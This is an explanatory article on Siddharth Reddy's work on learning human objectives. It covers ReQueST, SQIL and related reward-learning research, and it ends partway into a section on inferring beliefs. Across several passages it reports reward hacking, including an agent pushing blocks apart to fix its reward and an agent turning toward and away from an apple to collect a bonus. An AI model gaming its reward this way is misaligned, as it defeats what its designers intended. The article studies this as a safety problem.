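# Siddharth Reddy on learning human objectives

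## Siddharth Reddy's career and the problem of specifying rewards

Siddharth Reddy is a computer scientist who studies how machines can learn what people want from them. He received his doctorate from the University of California, Berkeley, in 2022. Most of his papers examine, in different settings, how a machine can serve a person who cannot write down what they want. An experienced driver, for example, can recognize good driving but would struggle to express it as a formula for a computer. In his doctoral thesis, *Building Assistive Sensorimotor Interfaces through Human-in-the-Loop Machine Learning*, Reddy (2022) argued that if a person cannot specify the task in a form the machine can read, the machine has to infer it from what the person does.

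People's role varies from project to project. In ReQueST, a method from 2019, they judge imagined behavior. In SQIL, a method for imitating experts, they supply recordings of a task done well. In his work on assistance, they operate the machine while a program helps.

### Career

Reddy's first published research dealt with human learners. As an undergraduate at Cornell, he worked with Thorsten Joachims, Igor Labutov and Siddhartha Banerjee on flashcard software, which has to divide a student's time between new cards and old ones the student is starting to forget. In *Unbounded Human Learning*, Reddy, Labutov and colleagues (2016) modeled the decks of cards as a network of queues. A card moves up a deck when the student recalls it and down a deck when she forgets it. The model gives a rate at which to review each deck, and it predicted that learning would fall sharply once new cards arrived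 too fast. After checking its formula for forgetting against some 860,000 logged flashcard reviews, the team confirmed this prediction in an experiment with online workers. At Berkeley, Reddy again fitted models of people to records of their behavior and then used the models to help them.

Anca Dragan and Sergey Levine advised him there. Reddy recalls in the thesis that he was new to both robotics and reinforcement learning when they pitched him a project in March 2017. The project was on shared autonomy, in which a person and an automated assistant control a machine together, and it became a chapter of the thesis.

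During his doctorate he also interned at the AI laboratory DeepMind, where he developed ReQueST with its researchers Jan Leike and Shane Legg and his two Berkeley advisers. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) presented the method. Leike later sat on his thesis committee, but the thesis includes neither ReQueST nor SQIL. Its three main chapters all concern people controlling machines, so it leaves out much of his work on learning objectives. His entry in the computer science bibliography dblp, *Siddharth Reddy*, lists papers up to 2023.

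### Reinforcement learning on a country road

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods in which a program, called the agent, learns to collect as much numerical reward as it can. For example, the agent might control a self-driving car stuck behind a cyclist just before a blind bend. The car's situation includes its position, its speed and whatever its cameras pick up. Its two possible actions are to overtake now or wait.

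A reward function is a rule that gives each step of behavior a number, and the agent tries to maximize the total. For example, an engineer might assign 2 points for a step at normal speed, 1 point for a step at the cyclist's pace, and minus 10 for a step in which the car forces an oncoming driver to brake. A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses an action in each situation, and a trajectory is the sequence of situations and actions that results.

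Overtaking earns more at once, 2 points against 1. But the next step matters too, and the Q-value takes it into account. The Q-value of an action in a given situation is the total future reward that the agent can expect after taking it. Say there is an even chance that a car is coming round the bend. If the agent waits, any oncoming car will have gone by at the next step, the road will be in full view, and it can overtake safely. Over two steps the sums are:

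Q(overtake now) = 2 + (½ × −10 + ½ × 2) = −2

Q(wait) = 1 + 2 = 3

So an agent with a good policy waits. The same principle applies to real problems, though they have many more steps and designers often make later rewards count for less.

The "even chance" in this calculation came from a dynamics model, which predicts what situation follows from an action. An agent with a good dynamics model can do the calculation before it acts, but an agent without one has to estimate its Q-values from experience, which here means overtaking on blind bends and recording the outcomes.

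Safe exploration is the problem of learning about an environment without causing harm in the process. The problem hardly exists in a simulator, where the worst that can happen is that someone restarts the program, as Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*. On a road, an agent's mistakes can hurt people. In *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours*, a DeepMind post about ReQueST, Leike and Reddy (2019) took on what they called the hardest version of the problem, where the agent starts out knowing neither how its environment works nor where the dangers lie. A dynamics model supplies only the first kind of knowledge. It can predict that an oncoming driver will brake, but the agent needs a reward function to recognize that this is bad.

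The reward function may also be faulty. The engineer's rule doesn't mention the cyclist, so a pass that leaves ten centimeters of room earns the same 2 points as one that leaves two meters. If squeezing by saves time, the agent will learn to squeeze by. Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent earns high reward from a faulty reward function or model without doing what the person wanted. The engineer can add a penalty for passing too close, but then the car may hang back behind every cyclist for miles, and she will need another patch. Reddy and colleagues observe in the ReQueST paper that users can easily define the reward for games such as Go, since the rules determine who has won. For driving, users may be unable to foresee everything the agent could do, let alone assign the right reward to it.

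Now suppose the engineer gets the rule right for every road the car trains on, but all the training takes place in summer. In January the car meets ice. The difference between the situations seen in training and those met later is called distribution shift. A policy that brakes late does well on dry asphalt and badly on ice. The shift does more damage when the reward function is also learned from data, because the rewards it assigns to a skidding car are then not based on any evidence about skidding. Leike and colleagues considered this the more severe case. Further training can sometimes repair a policy if the learned reward is still sound, but an agent with a bad learned reward will train toward the wrong goal.

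### Learning rewards from people before ReQueST

Researchers learn reward functions despite that risk because people can often judge behavior even when they cannot specify a reward function for it. A reward model is a learned estimate of the reward function a person has in mind, and by 2017 researchers had several ways to train one. One was to use demonstrations, which are recordings of a person or expert performing the task. Demonstrations are of little use when the person cannot perform the task, as with a robot that has dozens of joints and a body nothing like a human one.

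In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues asked people for comparisons instead. Three processes ran at the same time. The agent acted in a simulated environment and adjusted its policy to earn more reward from the current reward model, a neural network. The program showed a person pairs of one- to two-second clips of this behavior, and the person picked the better clip, called the two equal or declined to compare them. The program also trained the reward model to fit the person's choices.

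A formula connects the choices to the numbers. Write R(A) for the sum of the predicted rewards over clip A, and R(B) for the same sum over clip B. The predicted probability that the person prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = exp R(A) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B))

If the sums are equal, the prediction is 50 percent. If A's sum is 3 and B's is 2, the prediction is about 73 percent for A. If the person keeps choosing B, training lowers the rewards in A and raises those in B until the predictions match the choices. The researchers also assumed a 10 percent chance that any answer was random, since people make mistakes even on easy comparisons.

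The method needed surprisingly little human time. On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained on 700 human comparisons came close to matching agents that had access to the true reward. Atari games were harder. With 5,500 human comparisons, the agent learned a good deal on most of them, but it never got past the first level of Qbert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing to watch. The more interesting tests involved new behaviors with no reward function to match. In less than an hour, the researchers used 900 comparisons to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips and land upright. They used about 1,300 to teach an agent in the racing game Enduro to keep level with other cars for much of the time. The researchers gave the feedback for these behaviors themselves, so the results are weak evidence of how well an outsider would have done.

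One of Christiano and colleagues' side experiments bears directly on Reddy's later work. When they collected comparisons only at the start of training, the reward model captured just part of the true reward, and the agent exploited what was missing. In Pong it sometimes learned to avoid losing points without ever trying to score, and rallied endlessly. Distribution shift had led to reward hacking. The policy moved on to behavior that nobody had judged, and the reward model's predictions about it were wrong. Their remedy was to keep asking for comparisons throughout training. This works, but the agent does the wrong thing before a person sees a clip of it and marks it down, although such mistakes are harmless in Pong.

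Human attention is scarce, so it matters which comparisons people are asked to make. Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models and chose pairs of clips on which they disagreed, using disagreement as a rough measure of uncertainty. Selecting pairs this way made results worse on some tasks. In the same year, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) used a more deliberate method in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, where a program constructed the trajectories to compare based on what the person's answer would reveal.

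*Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Bıyık and Sadigh, 2018) assumes that the person's reward is a weighted sum of features that a designer has picked by hand. For the car behind the cyclist, these might be speed and the width of the gap. The program starts with a range of possible weightings, and each answer makes some of them less likely. It then asks about the pair of trajectories whose *less* informative answer would narrow that range the most. A fast pass with a narrow gap against a slow pass with a wide one is a good question, because either answer makes many weightings less likely. If one pass is both faster and wider, nearly everybody will prefer it, so the program learns almost nothing from the answer.

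In a simulated driving task, this approach learned the desired reward sooner than methods that chose their questions passively or did not construct them, and Sadigh and colleagues then tried it with real people. The simulated test was small, though. *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which reused the task, describes a highway with one other car on a fixed course. Constructing each question also kept the person waiting, so Bıyık and Sadigh produced questions in batches, although this meant they needed more of them.

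The program computed the trajectories in these questions from equations of motion, so a person could in principle reject a reckless pass that no car had made. This is an advantage over comparing clips of past behavior, but somebody had to supply the equations and choose the features. A car that learns from camera images in an unfamiliar place doesn't start with either the equations or the features.

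By 2018 there was enough of this work for a research program. Leike and colleagues proposed reward modeling as a route to agent alignment, their term for getting agents to behave as their users intend. A reward model learns what to achieve from the user's feedback, and reinforcement learning then trains the agent to achieve it. The proposal assumes that machines can learn people's intentions accurately enough and that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behavior. The second assumption is plausible for a passenger, who can tell a frightening ride from a smooth one without being able to drive. The first is much less certain. Leike and colleagues acknowledge that success is not guaranteed and that the approach's greatest weakness may be that agents can exploit flaws in the reward model.

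In the same paper, Leike and colleagues wrote that the problem with feedback on an agent's own behavior is that it is "only reactive". To prevent a disaster, a person must be able to mark it as one before it occurs, which requires a reward model that is accurate in situations the agent has never encountered. They suggested that a generative model, a program that produces realistic artificial data, might create hypothetical scenarios for people to judge, but they were not very hopeful. Videos of unvisited situations might leave out important details or make no sense to a viewer. They thought feedback in ordinary language might be more practical.

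A year later Leike and Reddy described the gap in stronger terms. Existing methods, they wrote, require people to evaluate an agent acting in its environment, so the agent has to visit an unsafe state before anyone can object to it. This is too broad a description of the whole field, since Sadigh and colleagues had used constructed trajectories, but it fits the methods that had scaled to neural networks and raw images, such as that of Christiano and colleagues. Someone who has compared a thousand clips of a car on dry summer roads has expressed no view about skidding on ice, so the reward model's score for a skid is a guess. The same method could get her view only if the car skidded. ReQueST was Reddy's attempt to get such judgments before the agent reaches an unsafe state.

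## ReQueST: learning a reward from imagined behavior

Suppose a trolley is heading toward people on a track, and the conductor can divert it onto another track. A consequentialist conductor picks whichever track leads to less harm. A deontologist refuses to steer the trolley into somebody, even to save others. In ordinary cases they act alike: both divert if the other track is empty and carry on if it has more people on it. Reddy and colleagues point out that a machine therefore cannot learn which value system a person holds from judgments of these common cases. It can learn this from a single unusual case, in which there are several people ahead and fewer, but not zero, on the other track. That case may never occur in training, but a program can generate it and ask the person to judge it.

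ReQueST, short for "reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization", automates the search for such cases. The program shows a person imagined trajectories, called hypothetical queries, to judge. The method consists mostly of deciding which trajectories to imagine.

### How the method works

The program first learns what can happen in the training environment. An agent takes random actions there without supervision, and the program fits a generative model to the recordings. One part of this model gives the probability of each starting situation, and the other, a dynamics model, gives the probability of each step that follows. Multiplying these probabilities along a trajectory τ gives p(τ), the probability of the whole trajectory.

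To make a query, the program adjusts an imagined trajectory little by little to increase

J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

J is the acquisition function, which scores how useful labeling the trajectory would be. The term log p(τ) is higher for more realistic trajectories, and λ sets how much realism counts. An imagined car may jump across a field between frames if λ is zero, but if λ is very large, the car does only what the dynamics model predicts, and the search may miss the rare cases that make the method worthwhile.

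Ideally J would measure how much better the final agent would perform once the person had answered. Nobody can compute that for a realistic task, because it means averaging over all possible trajectories, and the program doesn't know where the agent will eventually work. Reddy and colleagues substituted four simpler scores and made a separate query with each:

- *Uncertainty.* The query contains steps on which several copies of the reward model disagree, so the answer is likely to change their predictions.
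- *High predicted reward.* The query shows what the model currently rates as excellent behavior. If the person disagrees, she has found an opening for reward hacking before any agent could use it.
- *Low predicted reward.* The query shows what the model rates as terrible. This adds unsafe examples to training data that would otherwise contain few.
- *Novelty.* The query differs as much as possible from everything labeled so far. This helps most at the start, when the model's estimates of its own uncertainty are poor.

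The person labels each step of each query good, neutral or unsafe. The program then retrains four neural networks to predict her labels, using the same data for all four, so that they differ only in their random starting values. It averages their probabilities for each label and multiplies each average by a fixed reward for that label. The program repeats this cycle until she is satisfied that the high-reward queries look good, the low-reward ones look bad, and the uncertain ones are hard for her to judge too.

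Say two of the networks give an imagined step a 0.9 probability of being good, and the other two give it 0.1. All four assign the rest to "unsafe". The average is 0.5 for each label. To measure disagreement, the program calculates how far each network's probabilities lie from the average, using a quantity called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a network at 0.9 it is

0.9 × ln(0.9 / 0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.5) ≈ 0.37 nats

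A nat is a unit of information based on natural logarithms. The networks at 0.1 are as far from the average as those on the other side, so the mean disagreement is also 0.37 nats. If all four networks had output 0.5, the average would be the same but the disagreement would be zero, so this case would not be chosen for an uncertainty query.

In one of the experiments a good step earned 1 and an unsafe step minus 10, so the predicted reward is

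0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−10) = −4.5

These numbers give an agent reason to be very cautious, since even a step with a 90 percent chance of being good has a slightly negative predicted reward. In the other main experiment, the researchers set the rewards at 10 for good and minus 1 for unsafe so that a car would not drive too cautiously. With those rewards, the same even odds would give a predicted reward of plus 4.5. So ReQueST, as tested, learns which behavior is good or unsafe, but a designer still decides how much weight to give safety. Reddy and colleagues note that the method could predict numerical rewards directly. They used three labels because these made the experiments simpler and are easier for a person to give.

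Once the reward model is ready, the agent uses the dynamics model to look for the sequence of actions with the highest total predicted reward. It takes the first action, then plans again from the resulting state.

### Navigation and car racing

Reddy and colleagues ran their main tests on two tasks. In the simpler one, an agent moves around a square and has to reach a goal region without entering a trap. During training it starts in the lower left corner, near the goal. In the test it starts in the opposite corner, near the trap, and has to go around it. A simulated user, a program standing in for a person, labeled each position as in the goal, in the trap or in neither.

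They compared ReQueST with two baselines that could get feedback only on places the agent went in training. One moved at random, and the other pursued the highest predicted reward, as in the method of Christiano and colleagues. Both rarely went near the trap. Their reward models identified none of the unsafe positions, and their final agents got caught in the trap 75 percent of the time and never reached the goal. With ReQueST, the reward model identified every unsafe position, and the final agent never entered the trap, but it reached the goal in only roughly 60 to 80 percent of attempts in the results that Leike and Reddy plotted.

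The same task produced a case of reward hacking. All the reward models started from a few clumsy demonstrations, which ran up and to the right from the starting corner into the goal. The networks extrapolated that farther up and to the right was better, even beyond the goal, so an agent with that reward model would have gone past it. ReQueST's first high-reward queries were in the far upper right corner. The simulated user labeled them neutral, and later queries clustered inside the goal. The baselines never queried that corner and kept the error.

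This shows that a high-reward query can expose a mistake before deployment, but not that such queries are necessary. When Reddy and colleagues removed each kind of query in turn, only removing the uncertainty queries hurt performance in navigation. Novelty queries also tended to end up in the corners, so they may have supplied the same correction as the high-reward ones.

The other task was Car Racing, a video game seen from above, in which a car earns reward for each new patch of road and loses some for leaving the road. Here the program had to learn its dynamics model from images. The ReQueST agent scored close to 1,700 at its best, while both baselines stayed under 1,000. Training and test used the same starting conditions, so distribution shift can't explain the gap. The baselines' trajectories were too similar and seldom showed the car off the road, so their reward models were poor at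 telling good driving from bad. In ReQueST's low-reward queries, the car drove onto the grass as fast as possible, and removing these queries hurt performance more than removing any other kind of query.

To separate the benefit of choosing queries from the benefit of imagining them, the researchers also tested a baseline that drew its queries at random from the generative model. It did far worse than ReQueST in Car Racing but only learned more slowly in navigation, so most of the benefit in navigation came from being able to query any point on the map.

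The two tasks also needed opposite settings of λ. Navigation required λ = 0. In Car Racing, unconstrained imagined trajectories made no sense to a viewer, so the researchers started each query from a real recorded frame and made the rest follow the dynamics model's predictions. A user with a new task would have to find the right balance by trial and error.

### How far the safety claim holds

Leike and Reddy wrote that ReQueST can train a reward model to detect unsafe states without visiting them. The perfect record behind this claim comes only from the navigation task, where the researchers had written the dynamics model by hand. Each query was a single jump from the start to any point on the map, so queries could include the trap without any information about how an agent might get there. Reddy and colleagues call this setup a sanity check. The Car Racing experiment partly addresses this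 limitation because its dynamics model was learned, but they reported only the car's total reward, not how often it left the road.

Random data collection is a more serious problem. A car that steers at random to learn how cars move will crash. Reddy and colleagues reply that one generative model can serve many tasks, so the data need not be collected again for each one, but the first round of collection would still endanger people nearby. Their better reply is that the model could learn from recordings of careful people and of past accidents. In 2019 they had not tested whether a model trained only on careful behavior could generate careless behavior well enough for anyone to judge it.

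ReQueST also has no advantage when real experience already covers what matters. Without distribution shift, it did about as well as the baselines or worse, both in navigation and in a side test on recognizing handwritten digits. Reddy and colleagues explain that real trajectories are better training data in that case. This seems right, and it limits the case for imagined queries to settings where ordinary experience leaves out something important, like the trap.

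All of these experiments used simulated users, who never get bored or misread a blurry picture, instead of people. Reddy and colleagues did this to test the queries under ideal conditions, which is reasonable for a first paper but doesn't show whether people can answer them. They also concede that a person may be unable to judge behavior that plays out over a long time, such as the running of a public transit system or a course of drug treatments. They suggest combining ReQueST with recursive reward modeling, in which people train agents on easier tasks to help them evaluate harder ones, but they did not try this.

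### A test with real people

DeepMind took up several of these objections in a larger study, *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022). The researchers built a three-dimensional arena that the agent sees in the first person. The agent's task is to eat three apples. Two lie in the open, and the third is behind a gate that opens when the agent steps on a button. In one version the arena has no walls, and the agent can fall off the edge.

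Twenty contractors spent 160 person-hours exploring such arenas, with instructions to go everywhere and do everything except the unsafe thing. The researchers trained the dynamics model on recordings of this exploration. A contractor then watched imagined clips and drew a curve under each with the mouse, high when the agent was close to an apple and at the bottom when it was close to the edge. This took 10 person-hours. The first 500 clips came from random actions, and the next 200 from a search for high or low predicted reward. The study did not use uncertainty or novelty queries.

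Training with ReQueST involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls than conventional reinforcement learning, depending on the size of the arena. Even in the best case, the conventional agent fell more than 900 times before it learned to stay on. All of the falls counted for ReQueST happened when contractors slipped while exploring. But the conventional agent went on to eat all three apples, while the ReQueST agent averaged two and an agent moving at random averaged one.

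The researchers also answered the question left open in 2019, at least for this arena. They removed every recording that contained a fall, trained a new dynamics model and collected new curves. The resulting agent was about as safe as before. It helped that contractors could see an edge coming and mark the approach as bad. Rahtz and colleagues point out that some dangers have no such warning signs, such as a robot letting go of a porcelain cup over a stone floor.

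In another version of the arena, the environment signaled the conventional agent's reward through the distance between two blocks. That agent learned to push the blocks apart, which fixed its reward at a high level, and largely ignored the apples. Only ReQueST agents could do the task. Their reward came from the contractors' curves, so moving the blocks could not raise it. This advantage is a merit of the method. The contractors had also marked contact with the blocks as unsafe.

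The method still had many problems. Apples appeared and disappeared in the imagined clips, and long clips sometimes turned into a jumble of colors. This made the clips harder to judge and the plans less reliable. When the contractor used the original three labels instead of curves, the agent barely managed to eat one apple, because only about 10 of the 500 random clips showed an apple being eaten. Planning was also slow. An episode of about 15 seconds took 15 minutes, even with 50 machines working in parallel.

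The most instructive failure was a new case of reward hacking. A predicted reward that rises near an apple gives the agent no reason to eat it, so the researchers added a hand-written bonus whenever the predicted reward rose high and then suddenly dropped, as it does when an apple disappears. The agent learned to collect the bonus without eating the apple, by walking up to it, turning sharply away, and turning back to do it again.

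A bigger weakness in the safety result is that the researchers chose the reward model's settings by running agents in the actual arena. They did this because they could not find a good way to predict an agent's performance from the reward model alone. They acknowledge that this would not be possible in a real application. With a physical robot, each trial would carry the risk that ReQueST is supposed to remove.

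### Later work on imagined queries

In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026), another group, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, ran ReQueST on Car Racing with a real person giving the labels. They found that the computer needed more than three minutes to construct each 50-step query. Their best ReQueST model used 75 queries, which meant about four hours of waiting on top of the labeling.

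Their own method, DROPJ, does not use the search. A person drives the car inside the learned simulator for five minutes, making mistakes on purpose, and the program cuts the drive into clips. Average scores were higher than ReQueST's when the clips were given the same kind of labels, but the statistical evidence was weak (p = 0.06) and the car left the road just as often. Safety improved when the person instead compared pairs of clips and also said whether each clip was safe. The program gave more weight to choices based on safety, and the car slowed down for bends and stayed on the road.

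This approach requires somebody who can drive. With ReQueST, people only have to judge behavior, which is useful for machines that few can operate, and its search can find failures that a driver wouldn't think of. Kazantzidis and colleagues found a few kinds of situations that only ReQueST's queries had covered, and they suggest adding a round or two of its search when time permits. They call ReQueST the closest method to their own. They also report that *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models* (2023) adopted ReQueST's idea but used comparisons instead of labels.

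Other researchers have developed similar ideas without saying they drew on ReQueST. *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), which does not cite ReQueST, generates new surroundings as well as new behavior. For a delivery robot, it might change a stretch of grass to gravel to test whether the person minds the detour or the surface. In a study with 25 people, CRED recovered the intended rewards on the delivery task more accurately with six questions than two rival methods did. But it starts with a working simulator and a hand-picked list of features, and ReQueST was designed to need neither. *PRIMT* (2025) uses large pretrained models to write short programs that produce the robot's trajectories, so it relies on general knowledge about the task instead of searching through a learned dynamics model.

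Like the high-reward query, a method for language models looks for errors in the reward model before a policy can exploit them. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) train one model to write poor answers that a reward model scores highly, then add these answers to the reward model's training data. This made the reward model harder to exploit.

Imagined video has meanwhile improved a great deal. In *Ctrl-World*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained a model on some 95,000 recordings of a robot arm, about 19,000 of them failures, and it produces coherent video for more than 20 seconds. People picked out the successes among imagined attempts at a task, and training the robot further on those raised its success by 44.7 percent. The robot copies the approved attempts, so there is no reward model to question or correct. *VLAW* (2026) builds on the same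 video model and does train a model to judge success from video and text. That second model was not accurate enough until the researchers trained it on labeled attempts by the real robot, so the robot has to act first.

Even with better video, ReQueST still depends on its dynamics model. In *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues (2024) treat errors in the dynamics model as a limit on how good the agent can become, because judgments about reward cannot correct wrong predictions about what will happen. Their method also asks people to compare imagined trajectories, but its final policy avoids behavior for which either the dynamics model or the reward model is uncertain. ReQueST's planner instead uses both models' average predictions without adjusting for uncertainty. *RENEW* (2026) uses people's preferences to correct a learned simulator's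 errors where a planner could exploit them.

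## Learning from expert and mistaken demonstrations

In ReQueST, people judge behavior. When people demonstrate a task instead, the designers of a learning system have to decide how far to trust the demonstration. Reddy wrote two papers with Dragan and Levine that make opposite assumptions. The SQIL paper assumes the demonstrator is an expert and gives a simple way to imitate her. The other, from 2018, assumes she acts sensibly on mistaken beliefs about how the world works, and tries to infer those beliefs.

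### Why copying an expert goes wrong

The most direct way to use demonstrations is behavioral cloning, which trains a program to predict the action the expert took in each recorded situation, much as an image classifier is trained to label photographs. The training doesn't account for what each action leads to. Suppose a cloned driver drifts half a meter toward the edge of the road. The expert never drifted, so the recordings contain no example of steering back. The program may steer the wrong way, which takes the car even further from the situations in the recordings.

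These errors compound. If the car has a one in a thousand chance of leaving the road at each step and never gets back, it will spend an average of about 5 steps off the road in a 100-step drive and about 19 in a 200-step drive, nearly four times as many. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Of Moments and Matching*, proved that the gap between a cloned agent's performance and the expert's can grow with the square of the task's length. If the agent instead practices and learns to match the expert's behavior over whole trajectories, that gap grows at most in proportion to the length. They add that where mistakes cannot be undone, matching the expert that closely may require the agent to make errors less and less often as tasks get longer.

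Inverse reinforcement learning is an older alternative to cloning. It looks for a reward function that would make the expert's behavior the best choice, and an agent can then train on that reward. The reward gives an agent that has left the road a reason to return. In 2016 Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon introduced a popular variant, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL). A discriminator network learns to tell the agent's steps from the expert's, and the agent earns reward for steps that the discriminator mistakes for the expert's. Because the agent and the discriminator train against each other, GAIL is hard to get working, particularly with images.

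### The soft Bellman equation

Both of Reddy's papers assume that people usually choose the action with the highest Q-value but sometimes choose a worse one. The probability of action *a* in situation *s* is

P(a in s) = exp Q(s, a) / Σ exp Q(s, a′)

where the sum runs over all the available actions. It is the same formula that Christiano and colleagues used for choices between clips. A driver whose Q-values are −2 for overtaking and 3 for waiting will wait about 99 percent of the time.

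The soft Bellman equation connects these Q-values to rewards and dynamics:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × average of V(s′), where V(s′) = log Σ exp Q(s′, a′)

R is the reward for the step, and s′ is the situation that follows. The average covers every s′ that the dynamics allow. γ, a number between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards. V is called the soft value because it lies a little above the best available Q-value.

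Different methods solve the equation for different unknowns. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the expert's actions and the dynamics and solves for the reward. SQIL makes up a reward and solves for Q-values. The 2018 method starts from the person's actions and a known reward, and solves for the dynamics she assumes.

### SQIL

SQIL stands for soft Q imitation learning. Ordinary soft Q-learning stores the agent's past steps in a replay buffer and repeatedly samples from it to fit a network's Q-values to the equation above. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2019), in *SQIL*, made three changes. They put the expert's demonstrations in the buffer before training and gave every step in them a reward of 1. They gave every step of the agent's own experience a reward of 0. They drew half of each sample from the demonstrations and half from the agent's experience.

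The agent can therefore learn from rewarded steps that it has never taken itself. In their acknowledgments, Reddy and colleagues trace the idea to the film *Blade Runner*, in which a manufacturer gives androids false memories to make them easier to control.

Here is one update. Suppose that the next situation offers two actions, both with a Q-value of 0, and that γ is 0.9. The soft value is log(1 + 1) ≈ 0.69, which discounting reduces to 0.62. The targets toward which training moves the Q-values are:

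Demonstrated step: 1 + 0.62 = 1.62

Agent's own step: 0 + 0.62 = 0.62

If these are the two actions in one situation and training reaches both targets, the agent will copy the expert there 73 percent of the time. A step into that situation from somewhere the expert never went earns no reward, but the soft value of what follows is now log(exp 1.62 + exp 0.62) ≈ 1.94, so the step's target is 0.9 × 1.94 ≈ 1.74. A step to another unfamiliar place still has a target of 0.62, so the agent learns to return to situations where it knows what the expert did.

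Cloning lacks this second effect, and SQIL can be understood as cloning with a correction. Any set of Q-values implies a reward for each step, namely Q(s, a) minus the discounted soft value of the next situation. Cloning doesn't constrain these implied rewards, so its Q-values can be anything away from the demonstrations. In 2014 Bilal Piot and colleagues added a penalty for large implied rewards. The penalty pushes the implied reward for each step toward zero, so a high value in one situation raises the values of the steps that lead to it.

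Reddy and colleagues showed that a squared version of this penalty leads almost exactly to SQIL. Leave out discounting, and write D for the implied reward of a demonstrated step and λ for the weight of the penalty. The cloning loss is V(s) − Q(s, a). Since Q(s, a) = D + V(s′), the loss and the penalty add up to

V(s) − V(s′) − D + λD²

The terms in D are smallest when D = 1/(2λ), a constant positive reward for doing what the expert did. On the agent's own steps, only the penalty applies, and it pulls D toward 0. Over a whole demonstration, the V terms cancel except for the soft value of the starting situation, which SQIL drops.

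### Tests from unfamiliar starting points

The main test used Car Racing, a game later used for ReQueST. The expert, a trained program, provided 20 demonstration drives, always starting with the car facing along the track. Reddy and colleagues then turned the car 90 degrees at the start, so the agent had to get back onto the road from a position the expert was never in. SQIL scored 375 on average, compared with 480 for the expert. Cloning scored −45 and tended to drive straight into the grass, and GAIL scored −97.

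From the normal start, SQIL and cloning did equally well, with 704 and 698, so cloning failed because the car started turned. GAIL scored −66 even from the normal start, which means it never learned to drive, so its result is little evidence about unfamiliar starts. SQIL also had the advantage over cloning of practicing from the turned position. That matters outside a simulator, because SQIL had to drive on the grass to learn how to get off it, and it does not solve the problem of safe exploration.

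Reddy and colleagues used another game, Lunar Lander, to test which parts of the method matter. The player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The table gives each method's best success rate over 100 consecutive attempts in training, both from the starting point used in the demonstrations and from a new one.

| Method | Usual start | New start |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 89% | 93% |
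| SQIL | 88% | 89% |
| Behavioral cloning | 93% | 7% |
| GAIL, corrected version | 93% | 67% |
| GAIL, original version | 95% | 98% |
| SQIL without the agent's own experience | 87% | 12% |
| SQIL with γ = 0, so that consequences don't count | 84% | 41% |
| SQIL with experience from random actions | 82% | 47% |
| Regularized cloning | 89% | 66% |

Reddy and colleagues found that every part they removed was necessary from the new starting situation but made little difference from the usual one. They had expected regularized cloning to do as well as SQIL, but it did worse, which they attribute to the term for the starting situation.

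The original GAIL beat SQIL in this landing game, but only because of an accidental bias in its rewards. The rewards were always negative and stopped when the attempt ended, so the agent had an incentive to finish quickly, which helps in this game. The main comparison uses a version without this bias, which is fair, but the main results don't show that the original GAIL won.

SQIL also beat cloning on three Atari games and roughly matched GAIL on two simulated walking tasks. The method still needs some tuning. Reddy and colleagues recommend giving errors on the agent's own steps the same weight as errors on demonstrations, but they used a hundredth of that weight in Car Racing and a millionth in Lunar Lander.

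### What constant rewards leave out

SQIL's rewards depend on who took a step, regardless of its quality. As the agent improves, the buffer fills with expert-like steps that carry a reward of 0. If the agent copied the expert perfectly, the same step would have a reward of 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, so its average reward would fall to ½. Reddy and colleagues found that this did no harm if they stopped training once the error leveled off. They had no proof that SQIL ends up visiting the same situations as the expert, even with unlimited demonstrations. Unlike ReQueST, SQIL also doesn't produce a reward model that could train another agent.

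In later continuous-control tests by Swamy and colleagues, SQIL's performance collapsed during training. They describe SQIL as a degenerate case of their own method, AdRIL, which keeps updating its rewards as the agent changes and did not collapse. They argue that without those updates, SQIL has no guarantee about the quality of its result and its training has to be stopped early.

Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, traced the instability to the same source. SQIL's reward for a given step depends on which half of the buffer the step came from, so training has no single solution to settle on. Their method also learns only Q-values, but it uses no made-up rewards. It looks for the Q-values whose implied rewards best separate the expert's behavior from the agent's, and those rewards can then be calculated from the Q-values. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the implied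 rewards had a correlation of 0.99 with the true rewards, compared with 0.72 for rewards calculated in the same way from SQIL. The rewards still depend on the dynamics of the environment where the agent learned them, so they cannot simply be reused in a new one.

Later work has supported SQIL's use of constant rewards more than the particular values it chose. In *LS-IQ*, Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues (2023) started from inverse reinforcement learning with a penalty on squared rewards, applied to an even mix of the expert's steps and the agent's. They proved that this amounts to reinforcement learning with one fixed reward for the expert's steps and a lower one for the agent's. In the simplest case, the rewards are 1 and −1. The proof doesn't cover SQIL's rewards of 1 and 0, and the method they built on the proof matched or outperformed SQIL on simulated robots.

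SQIL now serves mostly as a baseline and a starting point for other methods. *Extrinsicaly Rewarded Soft Q Imitation Learning with Discriminator* (2024) adds a discriminator, although Reddy and colleagues saw not needing one as an advantage. *IL-SOAR* (2025) still cites the original SQIL paper.

### Inferring what a person believes

All of these methods assume that the demonstrator knows what she is doing. Suppose she brakes on ice as she would on dry asphalt and slides through a junction. SQIL would learn to brake late, and inverse reinforcement learning might conclude that she wanted to slide. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) proposed instead that her braking was close to the best choice for the road she thought she was on.

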